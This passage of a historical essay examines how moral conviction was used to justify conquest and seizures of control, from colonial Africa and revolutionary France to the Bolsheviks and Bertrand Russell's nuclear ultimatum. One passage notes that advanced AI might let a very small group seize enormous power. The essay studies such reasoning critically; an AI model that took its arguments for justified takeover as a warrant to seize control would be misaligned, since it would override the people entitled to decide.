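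The liberal economist Frédéric Passy attacked the colonisation of northern Vietnam in the same Chamber that December. In a preface to the 2024 edition of his speech, *Discours contre la colonisation française au Tonkin*, Benoît Malbranque observes that colonial doctrine offered humanitarian, economic and cultural motives that won over different people. Deputies who saw colonisation only as a duty could therefore vote with those who wanted markets and cared nothing for Africans.

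France conquered Madagascar in 1895 and annexed it the next year. The French abolished slavery on the island and then imposed compulsory labour on Malagasy men.

The colonisers' most respectable argument was that they would end slavery. Slave raiders were destroying communities in eastern and central Africa, and abolitionists had campaigned against them for decades. Ferry called the fight against the slave trade Europe's first duty, and cited the conference in Berlin at which governments had just agreed on rules for claiming African coasts. At a second conference, in Brussels, seventeen states signed a General Act in 1890 that listed what they considered the best ways to end the trade in the interior, starting with colonial administration, followed by garrisons, roads and railways. Across much of the continent, they also restricted the sale of modern firearms, which raiders used to take slaves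 but Africans also needed to resist Europeans.

King Leopold II of Belgium hosted the Brussels conference. He had won recognition for a colony of his own, the Congo Free State, by presenting it as a humanitarian enterprise, and his officers did fight slave traders in the eastern Congo. The colony's government also claimed most of the land and the wild rubber that grew on it. To make villagers collect the rubber, its soldiers and the agents of private companies took hostages, cut off hands, and flogged and killed people.

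George Washington Williams, a Black American minister and historian who had once admired Leopold's project, travelled through the Congo in 1890. In an open letter to Leopold, he accused the new state of trading in slaves itself. Protestant missionaries sent home testimony and photographs, and the British consul Roger Casement confirmed the abuses in a report that the British government published in 1904. Belgium took the colony from Leopold in 1908. These critics appealed to the same hatred of slavery that had helped Leopold get the Congo.

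The slave trade was the kind of concrete evil that Popper wanted reformers to fight. Its victims were already suffering, and almost every government condemned it. But those governments did not agree on who should govern the people in need of rescue, and nobody had asked those people whom they wanted to be governed by.

### Revolutionary France

Maigne appealed to the rights of man, but the revolutionaries who proclaimed those rights had also argued about spreading them by force. In May 1790 the National Assembly renounced wars of conquest and promised never to use French arms against the liberty of any people. By the end of 1791 the deputy Jacques-Pierre Brissot was calling for a crusade for universal liberty. French nobles who had fled the revolution were gathering troops in the German states, and Brissot wanted to strike first. He also expected the peoples of Europe to welcome the French.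 He had some record as a friend of the oppressed, having helped to found the Société des Amis des Noirs, an anti-slavery society (Beik, 1970, *January 20, 1792*).

Maximilien Robespierre answered Brissot on 2 January 1792 at the Jacobin Club, the most influential of the revolutionaries' political societies. He began his speech, *Discours de Maximilien Robespierre sur la guerre*, by admitting that he liked the idea of a war for liberty as much as Brissot did. If he had controlled France's forces, he said, he would long ago have sent an army into Brabant, in what is now Belgium, and freed the Dutch.

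He objected to the circumstances of the war. The king's court would direct it, and the court hated the revolution. War would strengthen ministers and generals, and citizens following the battles would stop watching the government. The French had barely secured their own rights, so they were in no position to give rights to others.

Robespierre also doubted that foreigners would be grateful. He thought that habit and education attach people even to a bad government, that "no one likes armed missionaries", and that people's natural response is to drive them out as enemies. A French army would remind Germans of how Louis XIV's troops had burned the Palatinate, which they knew far more about than the French constitution. In Catholic Brabant, suddenly introducing France's church reforms would only strengthen the Austrian ruler.

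Brissot's party won the argument, and France declared war on 20 April. According to L'Incorruptible, a bulletin published by Robespierre's modern admirers, the historian Claude Mazauric praises him for seeing so early how a war could lead the revolution astray. Robespierre was certainly a better forecaster than Brissot, but he never said that the French had no right to impose liberty on others. Assurance of a loyal government in Paris and a friendly public in Brussels would have removed most of his objections. Two years later, when he was the dominant figure in the government, he defended terror as an instrument of virtue.

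On 19 November 1792, after French armies had overrun Belgium, the National Convention offered fraternity and help to all peoples who wished to recover their liberty. On 15 December it went further, instructing its generals in occupied territory to proclaim the sovereignty of the people, abolish tithes, feudal dues and noble privilege, dismiss the existing authorities and hold elections. Nobles and officials of the old government could not stand in the first elections, and the inhabitants would contribute to the cost of their liberation. The Convention added that it would treat as an enemy any people that refused liberty and equality and wanted to keep its prince and privileged orders.

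Many Belgians wanted to keep their church and their old provincial constitutions. In November they could have declined French help, but after 15 December declining it made them enemies of France, much as refusal had made indigenous Americans rebels against Spain. The Convention called the Belgians sovereign but did not let them choose anything it had abolished.

General Dumouriez, who had conquered Belgium for the revolution, wrote to the Convention in March 1793 to protest that French agents were plundering churches and using force to obtain votes for annexation. He weakened his case by defecting to the Austrians a few weeks later. That April, the Convention adopted Georges Danton's proposal to promise not to interfere in the government of other powers, but France annexed Belgium in 1795. According to Beik, the war Brissot had argued for put his party to a test that led to its overthrow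 in the summer of 1793. Brissot was guillotined that October.

### The Bolsheviks and the Constituent Assembly

When the tsar fell in 1917, Russian liberals and socialists agreed that an elected Constituent Assembly should decide the country's future. By the time Russians voted that November, the Bolsheviks had seized power in the name of the soviets, the councils of workers, soldiers and peasants. According to the historian Lewis Siegelbaum's *Constituent Assembly*, the Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mainly from peasants, won about half of the 42 million votes, and the Bolsheviks won about ten million, or 24%.

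In *Theses On The Constituent Assembly*, Lenin (1917) argued that his party need not accept the election result. The Socialist Revolutionaries had split after drawing up a joint list of candidates, so voters could not choose between the wing that supported the Bolshevik seizure of power and the wing that opposed it. Most people, he said, had voted before they could understand what the revolution was achieving. Civil war had since begun, and he thought it left no chance of settling matters by formally democratic means. In any case, he considered the soviets a higher form of democracy than a parliament.

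Lenin's objection to the split list was fair and a good reason to vote again. He proposed new elections, but he also demanded that the Assembly first accept Soviet power without reservation, which would have settled the main question before anyone voted. He also wrote that the interests of the revolution "stand higher than the formal rights" of the Assembly, even if those rights had been in perfect order. His complaints about the election therefore made no difference to his conclusion.

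In his theses on the Constituent Assembly, Lenin wrote that treating the Assembly as a legal question was a betrayal of the workers, and that a few Bolshevik leaders had made this mistake. According to the editorial notes in his collected works, the Bolshevik group in the Assembly had regarded its opening as the last stage of the revolution. The party's Central Committee had him write the theses to correct them.

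The Constituent Assembly met once, on 5 January 1918 by the old Russian calendar. About 700 delegates approved an armistice with Germany and its allies and passed a land law before soldiers and Red Guards told them to adjourn. The next day, Red Guards kept them out. In its decree, *Dissolution of the Constituent Assembly* (1918), the soviets' Central Executive Committee argued that only a body representing a class, not the nation, could build socialism. According to a newspaper account in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Newspapers on the Constituent Assembly* (1918), Lenin defended the decree to applause from most of the hall and cries of "Dictator" from the left.

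The Socialist Revolutionaries had also wanted land reform and an end to the war. In an appeal to the peasants, translated in Korolev Perevody's *Reactions to the dispersal of the Constituent Assembly, January 1918*, they insisted that nobody had the right to impose his will on the people by force and objected to "bosses not chosen by the people". Their best evidence was a national congress of peasant soviets that gathered in Petrograd a few days after the dissolution. Most of its delegates supported the Assembly, and the Bolsheviks dispersed the congress too. If the soviets had really been a higher authority than the Assembly, the Bolsheviks should have respected this congress's position.

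The party's left wing approved of closing the Assembly because it believed this served socialism, but it condemned the next night's murder of two imprisoned liberal leaders. In February the liberals' own central committee declared the Assembly unfit to restore order and called for strong individual authority, followed by free elections once peace had returned. The Polish-German Marxist Rosa Luxemburg, writing in a German prison later that year, thought that if the Assembly no longer represented the voters, the Bolsheviks should have held another election.

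In 1920 the Bolsheviks tried to carry their revolution abroad. Polish troops had taken Kyiv that May. After driving them back, the Soviet leaders marched on into Poland, where they hoped the workers would rise and open the way to Germany. Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who commanded the advance, told his soldiers that they would bring happiness and peace to working people on their bayonets. Polish communists arrived with the army to form a government. But Polish workers and peasants joined up to fight the invaders, and in August the Red Army lost the battle for Warsaw.

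Lenin later admitted to the German communist Clara Zetkin that the Poles had seen the Red Army as enemies, not liberators. His colleague Karl Radek had warned him that they would. Robespierre had given the same warning, and like him, Radek did not object to the aim.

### Trotsky and Dewey

Leon Trotsky, who had organised the Red Army, wrote the fullest moral defence of these methods, *Their Morals and Ours* (1938), after Stalin had exiled him. In 1937 a commission under the American philosopher John Dewey had held hearings in Mexico on the charges against Trotsky at Stalin's Moscow trials, and it later cleared him. The hearings touched on the ethics of revolution. Dewey replied to *Their Morals and Ours* in August 1938 with "Means and Ends", and Novack (1965) describes their exchange in the magazine *The New International*. Former sympathisers had also been asking about Trotsky's responsibility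 for crushing a sailors' revolt at Kronstadt in 1921, as New Politics recounts.

Trotsky held that only an end can justify a means, and that the end needs a justification too. For a Marxist, he argued, an end is justified if it increases humanity's power over nature and abolishes the power of one person over another. Workers Vanguard's *On Revolutionary Morality* (2006) reprints the key passage, which also forbids revolutionaries to set some workers against others, try to make the masses happy without their participation, or teach them to worship leaders instead of trusting themselves.

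Trotsky wrote in *Their Morals and Ours* that nobody could fight a modern civil war without lying and without killing old people, women and children, so anyone who wanted victory over Franco in Spain had to accept this. He considered even a strike, with its bluffing and pickets, a small civil war. He took full responsibility for a 1919 decree that let the Red Army hold the relatives of treacherous commanders as hostages. He said that the decree had led to hardly any executions, and that greater severity at the beginning would have saved hundreds of thousands of lives. He thought it absurd to judge him and Stalin alike because both had taken hostages, arguing that a slave who uses violence to break his chains is not the moral equal of the owner who used violence to put them on.

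The comparison has force, since most people do judge the slave differently. But the slave is freeing himself, whereas the officials in 1919 already ruled the country and could arrest the commander's wife, who had enslaved nobody.

Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, agreed with Trotsky that a means can be justified only by its consequences. He then pointed out that "end" can mean either the result someone has in mind or the result that actually follows. Sincerely expecting certain means to liberate mankind does not show that they will. Anyone who judges means by their consequences therefore has to examine with an open mind what each available means is likely to bring about.

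Dewey thought Trotsky had deduced his means, the class struggle, from a supposed law of history instead of examining its consequences. He compared Trotsky to a doctor so sure of one biological law that he derives the only possible treatment from it and sees no need to look at anything else. Even if the law of history were true, it would not show that class struggle leads to liberation. There are also many ways to conduct a class struggle, and people can choose between them only by considering their consequences. Dewey suggested that this habit of deduction might explain some of what had gone wrong in the Soviet Union. He also thought orthodox Marxists shared with orthodox religion the belief that human purposes are built into the structure of the world.

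Trotsky meant to write a rejoinder, but other work prevented him. He might have said that he drew his law of history from the evidence of centuries of revolts and revolutions. Dewey could then have asked what evidence would change his mind. Trotsky himself ruled out making the masses happy without their participation, which should have counted against the march on Warsaw and probably against closing the Assembly. Victor Serge, a former Bolshevik who had admired him, acknowledged in his 1940 *Unpublished Manuscript on Their Morals and Ours* that the germs of Stalinism were already present in the party's heroic early years.

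Dewey's method exposes bad forecasts better than it protects the people who would have to live with the consequences. If an honest inquiry had found that closing the Assembly would liberate mankind, his argument would have given him no reason to object. A seizure of power is also a poor experiment, because the person who runs it soon controls the newspapers that report the result. The best available evidence comes from earlier attempts, such as the Belgians', from which the Bolsheviks could have learned a good deal by 1920.

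### How the four justifications compare

| Conquerors | Source of their right | Their explanation for a refusal | When their control would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain in the Americas | The pope's gift, and later a duty to rescue the innocent | Malice or barbarism | Never, under the pope's gift |
| Europeans in Africa | Superior civilisation | Inability to judge one's own good | Once Africans were civilised, with no date set |
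| Revolutionary France | Universal rights | Attachment to princes and privilege | Once a free government was in place |
| The Bolsheviks | The true interests of the working class | Voters who did not yet understand the revolution | Once class rule had disappeared |

All four groups had an explanation ready for people who refused them. Palacios Rubios claimed that almost all the islanders had submitted, which the Spanish took as confirmation that their monarchs were the rightful lords, but they also took resistance as evidence that people needed subduing. Rulers have no reason to ask for consent if they treat either answer as support, and it is hard to think of any reply from an American village, a Belgian town or the Russian voters that would have made these conquerors withdraw.

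They also expected to give up some or all of their power eventually, except for the Spanish monarchs, whose grant passed to their successors. But, like Henrik, they kept the decision about when to do so for themselves.

The justifications differed in whether conquered people could change their standing by adopting the conqueror's beliefs. A Belgian could become a good republican, and a Russian peasant could join the Bolsheviks. An Indigenous American who converted to Christianity could cite its teachings against the Spaniards, as Las Casas did on Indigenous Americans' behalf. Ferry ranked people by race, so Africans could not change their standing this way.

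The defenses also differed in how much truth they contained. The pope did not own the Americas, and no known law of history guarantees the liberation of mankind. But the Aztecs did sacrifice people, serfs and tenants in much of Europe did live under feudal lords, and slave raiders did burn African villages. When a would-be conqueror is right about an evil, he is harder to answer because his opponents can seem to be defending it. Las Casas and Williams answered such claims by describing what the supposed rescuers were doing.

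Radek and, for the most part, Robespierre objected that conquest would not work. Pelletan and the Socialist Revolutionaries objected that nobody had given the conquerors the right to rule, which would have been true even if the conquest had succeeded. The difference matters more as conquest becomes easier. A bloodless takeover would remove Robespierre's reason to fear popular resistance, but Pelletan could still ask whether anyone had invited it.

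## Was moral conviction a cause of these conquests or an excuse for them?

Pelletan's objection to Ferry holds whether or not Ferry was sincere, but sincerity matters for predicting who will try to take control. If conquerors wanted land and money and only talked about duty, a leader with a real conscience is probably safe, and the danger comes from greedy leaders. But if conquerors acted out of duty, a leader's conscience may itself make him dangerous.

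### How to tell a cause from an excuse

A moral reason is merely an excuse if the person who gives it would have done the same thing without it. Historians can't rerun the conquest of Mexico without Christianity, so they have to rely on indirect evidence.

Historians can check whether conquerors said the same things in private as in public. Leopold II called his Congo venture humanitarian, but in an 1877 letter to his envoy in London he wrote of securing "a slice of this magnificent African cake". He planned to send the explorer Henry Morton Stanley on what would look like an ordinary expedition, so that nobody would object. Private papers are seldom this blunt. A pious letter is also weaker evidence of motive than a cynical one, because its writer may be trying to impress the recipient or may be deceiving himself.

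Moral conviction is harder to fake when acting on it requires sacrifice. For sixty years from 1807, Britain used its navy and diplomats to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that the campaign cost nearly 2% of national income a year and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, losses far greater than any commercial motive could explain. The campaign also led to conquest. British ships bombarded Lagos in 1851 to end slave trading there, and Britain annexed the town ten years later. By then Lagos was a valuable port for palm oil, so some merchants wanted the same thing as the abolitionists.

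Willingness to take personal risks is also evidence of conviction. A missionary who risks his own life for the faith gives better evidence of it than a king who risks other people's lives.

The most useful evidence comes from choices in which conviction and interest conflict. Charles V may have given up income for the sake of his conscience when he halted new conquests in 1550 to hear the theologians. But the Crown also feared that the settlers were becoming an independent nobility, so the halt served its interests too. Ferry is harder to judge. He argued that duty, markets and national greatness were all reasons for the same expeditions, so his votes don't show which of them motivated him.

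### Regimes imposed by force

The political scientist John Owen's *The Clash of Ideas in World Politics* (2011) describes more than 200 cases over 500 years in which one state used force to change or preserve another state's system of government. In an earlier paper, *The Foreign Imposition of Domestic Institutions* (2002), Owen counted 198 cases between 1555 and 2000. Most of the cases fall into three long periods, and in each one states promoted only a few kinds of regime.

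| Period | Where | Regimes that states promoted |
|---|---|---|
| 1520s to 1680s | Central and Western Europe | Catholic, Lutheran, Calvinist |
| 1760s to 1850s | Europe and the Americas | Republican, absolute monarchist, constitutional monarchist |
| 1910s to 1980s | Most of the world | Communist, fascist, liberal democratic |

Haas (2012), in *Review Essay on John M. Owen*, dates the periods a little differently, to 1520–1650, 1770–1850 and 1917 to the present.

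States usually promoted their own institutions. This would be odd if they cared only about power, since a Catholic king who wanted an obedient neighbour could accept a Calvinist one. Haas argues that realists, who explain foreign policy mainly by the distribution of power between states, cannot account for Owen's findings. They would not expect leaders to devote scarce resources to other countries' institutions, especially when security is scarce, yet that is when leaders have done it most.

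This may be unfair to the realists, because a threatened state has more need of a reliable ally, and a government that shares its creed may be more reliable. Owen's *The Ideas-Power Nexus* found that governments promoted regimes because they thought it both right and in their interest. Suppressing a rival ideology in a neighboring country could make them safer at home and more influential abroad.

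However, the political interest itself depended on religious conviction. A Catholic prince had reason to fear a Protestant neighbour because a Protestant success across the border might encourage his own Protestant subjects to rebel. He had to plan around other people's religious beliefs even if he had none himself.

Haas also gives examples of leaders whose ideology seems to have worked against their interest. The Russian tsars had strong strategic reasons to ally with France but put it off for years because they feared what contact with a republic would do to their subjects. Germany passed up an excellent chance to attack Russia in 1905, after Japan had badly weakened it, and Haas thinks the two monarchies' shared principles were an important reason. But Russia eventually allied with France, and Germany went to war with Russia in 1914. Haas thinks Owen left open how strong considerations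 of power have to be before they override ideology, a question Haas has struggled with in his own work.

Convictions did not disappear between the three periods, so they cannot explain the pattern by themselves. Owen argues that networks of believers, such as the Jesuits or the Socialist International, took advantage of wars and revolutions to divide people into hostile camps across borders and push governments to act on ideology. The contest faded when states with one kind of regime clearly outperformed states with other kinds. The same beliefs could therefore be harmless for decades and then lead to war when governments became unstable.

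Owen studied the promotion of regimes abroad by force. The French decree of December 1792 and the Bolshevik march on Warsaw are clear examples, but the closing of the Constituent Assembly is not one, because the Bolsheviks were taking power at home. Owen's evidence also gives little support to Ferry's claim that he acted from duty, because Europeans conquered most of Africa between the 1880s and the First World War, when Owen found relatively little promotion of regimes by force.

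### What Soviet leaders said to one another

The opening of the Soviet archives let historians compare what Soviet leaders said in private with what they said in public, on a scale that is rarely possible. Stephen Kotkin, who used the archives for his biography of Stalin, found that the leaders talked about class enemies and capitalist encirclement in private much as they did in their propaganda. If their Marxism had been a show for the public, they would presumably have dropped it among themselves.

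Kotkin's earlier work suggests a reason for caution in treating what Bolsheviks said as evidence of what they believed. *Magnetic Mountain* (1995), a study of the steel town of Magnitogorsk, describes how residents learned to "speak Bolshevik", using the official language to get on in life whether or not they believed it. Members of the Politburo also had an audience, and by the late 1930s their colleagues could have them shot, so they too had a reason to profess beliefs they might not hold.

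Stalin's decision to force the peasants onto collective farms is better evidence. The state needed grain for the cities and export. That need would explain almost any plan to get more grain, but the state could have paid the peasants higher prices, as some of Stalin's colleagues preferred. Collectivisation caused widespread revolts and then a famine that killed millions, and it put the regime at risk. Kotkin argues that Stalin persisted because he was convinced that socialism could not survive while farming remained private, and that probably no other Soviet leader would have gone through with it.

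If Kotkin is right that Stalin collectivized agriculture out of conviction, a more cynical dictator would have killed fewer peasants. He might have been just as ruthless about staying in power, but he would have had no reason to risk that power by forcing peasants onto collective farms.

### The deadliest atrocities

Figures on mass killing cannot show how often moral conviction leads people to take control, because mass killing and conquest are different things. Stalin's secret police executed people he already ruled, and Brazza extended French influence without using force. The figures may still show whether conviction leads people to do terrible things they would otherwise have avoided.

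*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* lists fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. Of the other two, it attributes Leopold's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to competition between great powers, though it also gives some of the blame to colonial racism and nationalism.

The authors looked at 116 events that each killed more than 100,000 people, for a total of 266 million deaths. The ten worst account for 68% of those deaths. The authors counted only intentional mass killing, not accidental famines or epidemics, because they think intended deaths reveal more about what the killers wanted. They attributed 174 million deaths from mass violence, or 69%, to fanatical actors and 16% to non-fanatical ones. Totalitarian regimes were responsible for 60% and democracies for less than 3%.

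The authors are not historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. Some death tolls are very uncertain, especially for the Dungan Revolt in nineteenth-century China. The authors also had to decide how to group events, and they split the Second World War into three entries.

A few events account for much of the death toll, so the classification of a single event can noticeably change the result. The Taiping Rebellion, led by a man who considered himself a messiah, killed more than 20 million people. If poverty and hatred of the ruling dynasty were judged more important than his religion, moving 20 million deaths out of the fanatical column would lower that column's share from 69% to about 61%. Lowering it to half would require reclassifying nearly 50 million deaths, so the finding of a majority is fairly robust to this kind of error.

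It is less clear what the majority proves. The authors call fanaticism a "major driver" if it was, roughly, among the handful of most important causes. They also say that competition for power was present in essentially all atrocities, so the pursuit of power might count as a major driver of all ten.

The definition creates a further difficulty because willingness to use any means, including brutal violence, is one of the three marks of a fanatic. Anyone who has killed millions of people for a cause has therefore already shown one of them. The essay's partial answer is that Hitler, Lenin and Mao showed these traits years before they held power. In 1906, for example, Lenin advocated "a desperate, bloody war of extermination". He had no state to run and no massacre to excuse, so this is hard to dismiss as a later rationalisation. The evidence would be stronger if someone had also counted the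 revolutionaries who wrote such things but never killed anybody.

Personality is another possible cause. The essay describes the leaders of fanatical movements as almost always highly narcissistic, psychopathic or otherwise malevolent, and suggests that narcissism may lead such people to invent an ideology or repackage an old one. The leader's conviction would then come partly from his wish to dominate, while his followers might be ordinary people looking for meaning.

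Some readers objected that the essay was too lenient about liberal and anti-communist certainty. One pointed to Indonesia in 1965–66, when the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in an anti-communist purge, with encouragement and intelligence from Western governments that presented themselves as defenders of freedom. One author replied that fanatical anti-communism had driven the killings, and that the Western governments had betrayed liberal principles by supporting them. Another reader observed that Marxists often defend communism in the same way, by saying its leaders did not live up to it.

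The author replied that the two cases differ because a liberal government has to hide such operations from its own parliament and press, which may later expose them, whereas putting all power in the hands of one party is part of the Leninist plan. This is a good argument for preferring liberal institutions, but it does not help much with the question of motive, because officials in a liberal democracy could sincerely believe they were defending freedom and still help people commit mass murder. In another reply to a reader of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the author wrote that a power imbalance combined with liberal democratic norms gives "Pax Americana", and combined with fanaticism gives genocide, but the Indonesian killings happened during the Pax Americana.

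Statistical studies don't have to name one main driver. In *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities*, the economist Mukesh Eswaran (2021) assumes that the killers want territory, then adds the effect of dividing people into "us" and "them". Using data for 1800–2020, he found that religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with mass atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity. But a sense of belonging to a group is not the same as a belief about right and wrong, since a man may fight for his tribe without thinking his cause is better than his enemy's.

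### The case for interest and strategy

In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, Leader Maynard (2022) describes two arguments that scholars use to play down ideology. One is that few people who take part in mass killing seem deeply committed to any doctrine. The other is that radical ideologies are mostly symptoms of conditions such as war, social upheaval or authoritarian rule.

Benjamin Valentino's *Final Solutions* (2004) is the best-known argument that mass killing is a strategy. Valentino argued that small groups of leaders order it when they think it is the best way to achieve their most important goals, often after easier methods have failed. For example, an army that cannot catch guerrillas may attack the villages that feed them. The leaders need enough armed men and a public that does not interfere, but they do not need widespread hatred among the population.

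Valentino's account still leaves a large role for ideas. Communist leaders wanted to abolish private farming for ideological reasons, and killing became a means to that end when persuasion could not overcome resistance. Leader Maynard therefore cites Valentino as someone who thinks ideology and strategy are intertwined. Henrik reasons in a similar way when he concludes that a treaty will not stop the plague. His goal comes from moral conviction, and he decides to take control after coldly assessing the alternatives.

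In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder asked why great powers keep expanding after expansion has stopped making them safer. He argued that a few groups get the benefits while the whole country bears the burden. In Germany before 1914, landowners wanted tariffs on grain, which angered Russia, while heavy industry and the navy wanted a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain. The two sides traded support for each other's demands, and Germany ended up with more enemies than either would have chosen. To win over everyone else, such coalitions spread the myth that the country could be secure only by expanding.

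Economic accounts of empire also begin with the people who profit from it. J. A. Hobson, a British economist, argued in *Imperialism* (1902) that investors with more capital than they could use at home wanted governments to secure places to invest it abroad. He considered the enthusiasm of missionaries and philanthropists genuine, and compared it to the fuel of an engine that financiers controlled.

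Lance Davis and Robert Huttenback later examined company accounts and government budgets for *Mammon and the Pursuit of Empire* (1986). They found that by the late nineteenth century investments in the British Empire were generally no more profitable than investments at home, and that British taxpayers bore much of the cost of defending the empire. But the investors who gained and the taxpayers who paid were largely different people, so those with influence over policy could profit from the empire even if the country as a whole lost money. The findings therefore do not show that Britain kept its empire out of duty.

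Snyder noticed that people who spread myths can lose control of them. Leaders may come to believe their own propaganda, or find that a public brought up on it will not let them retreat. An excuse can also become a sincere motive in a later generation. A French deputy might have voted for the Madagascar expedition in 1885 to help the cotton trade, and praised the civilising mission because it sounded better. His grandson could have read about the mission at school and gone to Africa as a teacher because he believed in it.

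### Believers, conformists and opportunists

Leader Maynard rejects the choice between ideology and interest. Against the sceptics, he argues that most wars and upheavals pass without mass killing, so a crisis alone cannot explain it. Mass killing also often harms the people who order it. Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it very weak when Germany invaded four years later. In Guatemala, the military government massacred indigenous Maya communities to defeat a guerrilla movement, and many Maya joined the guerrillas as a result. Valentino could answer that leaders sometimes choose bad strategies. That would still leave the question of why they saw civilians as a threat in the first place, which Leader Maynard attributes to their ideology.

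He also argues that the ideas behind mass killing are extreme versions of ordinary ones about security, war and public order, and he disagrees with people who blame utopian dreams and extraordinary hatreds. Hardliners portray a group of civilians as dangerous, guilty of serious crimes and not part of the community. They present killing these civilians as a tough, soldierly duty that will bring great benefits later, and they insist there is no real alternative.

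King's College London's *What compels ordinary people to participate in unspeakable atrocity* lists the four cases that Leader Maynard studied in detail: Stalin's terror, the Allied bombing of cities in the Second World War, the Guatemalan massacres and the Rwandan genocide. The Allied bombing suggests that mass killing is not confined to fanatics. Elected governments killed hundreds of thousands of civilians and defended it as a military necessity, without wanting to exterminate the Germans or the Japanese. Peak (2023), in *Ideology and mass killing*, a review of the book, concludes that such politics does not require an especially extreme or hateful ideology. The bombing also counts against the view in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* that mass harm requires hatred, because a sincere belief that the killing is necessary can evidently lead to it too.

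If few perpetrators are true believers, ideology must influence the rest in some other way. Leader Maynard argues that some people are committed to it, some accept its claims without much thought, some conform because their superiors and friends expect it, and some use it to get what they want. A policeman who doubts that his prisoners are traitors may still arrest them if he thinks everyone around him believes they are.

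Although Leader Maynard studied killing, his account also fits conquest. Whether "the Spaniards" were sincere has no single answer, because members of the same expedition could have different motives. The friar might believe every word of the Requerimiento, the notary would certify the reading because that was his job, and the captain might be there for gold. The text would then be a cause of the friar's actions but an excuse for the captain's. The captain would still depend on the friar's belief, because he needed a licence from a Crown that wanted theologians to approve its wars.

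Some of these conquests would probably have happened without moral conviction. Leopold would probably still have taken the Congo, since he was looking for a colony before he settled on a humanitarian reason for having one. Captains would have gone to Mexico and Peru for gold without any friars, although the friars' beliefs changed the laws under which Spain ruled. The December decree is hard to imagine without people who believed in universal rights, even if the Convention also wanted Belgian money for the war.

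The Bolsheviks had an obvious interest in keeping power by January 1918, so closing the Assembly does not prove much about their sincerity. Their earlier lives reveal more, because many had spent years in prison or exile for a party that seemed to have no chance of ever governing. Someone who simply wanted to rule would have had little reason to do that.

All of these conquests needed thousands of people, so conformists and opportunists played a large part in them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that advanced AI might let a very small group, or even one person, gain enormous power without controlling a state. Whoever did so would need to persuade or pay fewer people, so their own sincere beliefs would matter much more.

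## Why was atomic war proposed as a way to save the world, and why was it refused?

For four years after it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. Nearly everyone expected the Soviet Union to build its own eventually, and many people thought the two countries would then fight a war that could end civilisation. Anyone who wanted to use the American monopoly to prevent that war had to act before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

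The best-known person to draw this conclusion was Bertrand Russell, a British philosopher who had gone to prison in 1918 for opposing the First World War. He held no command or government post, and he would have gained nothing from an American victory except the peace he expected it to bring everybody. Historians can argue about whether Ferry cared more for duty or for markets, but Russell had no commercial interest that would raise the same doubt about him.

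### Russell's advice, 1945 to 1948

On 1 September 1945, the day before Japan signed its surrender, Bertrand Russell wrote to his friend Gamel Brenan that only one thing could save the world, "a thing which I should not dream of advocating". He meant that America would have to make war on Russia within two years and use the atomic bomb to establish a world empire. The philosopher Ray Perkins quotes the letter in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994) as proof that Russell rejected a simple attack. Russell thought that force would work and still refused to recommend it.

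Within weeks he had found a version he could recommend, and he published it in a magazine article that October. He proposed a world confederation with control over armaments, and an ultimatum to the Soviet Union if it would not join. He thought a world government could justly go to war on four conditions: a country had refused to join and nobody could persuade it peacefully, the war could be won without exhausting the winners, the world government was democratic, and the war would lead to a system that made wars less likely.

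The same article contained a more modest plan. The United States could keep its monopoly for the time being and protect any country that allied with it and agreed not to make bombs. Perkins points out that this anticipated NATO, the Western alliance founded in 1949. Russell considered the plan less desirable and less effective than his confederation, but more realistic.

At first Russell hoped that threats would be unnecessary. In November 1945 he told the House of Lords that the Soviets would surely accept international control of atomic energy if someone put the case to them convincingly. The United States proposed this in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1947 Russell was saying that the rest of the world should insist on international control, even if that meant war. He thought it "highly probable" that the Soviets would give way. If they did not, he thought the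 war might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin", because only one side would have atomic bombs for the next year or two.

Russell was less hopeful in private. On 24 November 1947 he wrote to Albert Einstein that the only hope of peace, "and that a slender one", lay in frightening Russia. Nine days later he told the Royal Empire Society that he was inclined to think Russia would give in. The two remarks do not strictly contradict each other, but the speech made the policy sound safer than Russell seems to have believed it was.

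In February 1948 the Communists took power in Czechoslovakia. In March Russell still recommended the threat, but offered "no opinion" on whether the Soviets would comply. In May he wrote to an American correspondent, Walter Marseille, that communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. In under three years, he had gone from refusing to advocate war to recommending an ultimatum that he expected to lead to war.

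### Does it matter whether the threat would have worked?

Perkins distinguishes unconditional advocates of preventive war, who say the West should attack now or soon, from conditional advocates, who say it should attack unless the Soviets accept international control. He divides conditional advocates into optimists, who expect the Soviets to accept, and pessimists, who expect them to refuse. On his reading, Russell never advocated an unconditional attack. He publicly held the optimistic view from 1945 to 1947 and expressed the pessimistic one only in the letter to Marseille.

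Perkins thinks the optimistic view is morally better because its advocate does not recommend a policy he believes will lead to war. Another Russell scholar, Douglas Lackey, had called the October 1945 article a fairly straightforward call for preventive nuclear war. Lackey argued that the ultimatum demanded the end of Soviet sovereignty, so it made almost no difference that war was threatened only if the Soviets refused. Perkins replies that the Soviets would have given up only the right to arm and make war, and could have remained socialist.

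Perkins is right that this is much less than surrender. But the Requerimiento was conditional too, and it also blamed any deaths on the people who refused. Russell's offer was far more honest, since the Soviets could read it and had some idea who was making it, but they still had to choose between obeying and being attacked. Perkins judges the policy mainly by the risk of war. If the Soviets had given in without a war, though, the West would still have taken control of their defences by threatening them.

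Russell's argument also depended less on his optimism than Perkins suggests. Henrik's formula fits the threat if we replace the chance that he would rule well with the chance that the Soviets give in, and bad rule with a short, one-sided war. Let q now be the chance of a great atomic war if the West makes no threat, with peace worth 1 and the great war worth 0.

Suppose the short war is worth 0.4. If the chance of the great war is 50%, the threat looks worthwhile as long as the Soviets are more than 17% likely to give in. Once the chance of the great war passes 60%, the threat looks worthwhile even if the Soviets are certain to refuse.

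Russell thought a great war was likely under any policy that led to neither world government nor surrender, so his case for threatening the Soviets hardly depended on their giving in. That may be why he kept recommending the threat for a while after losing his optimism in early 1948.

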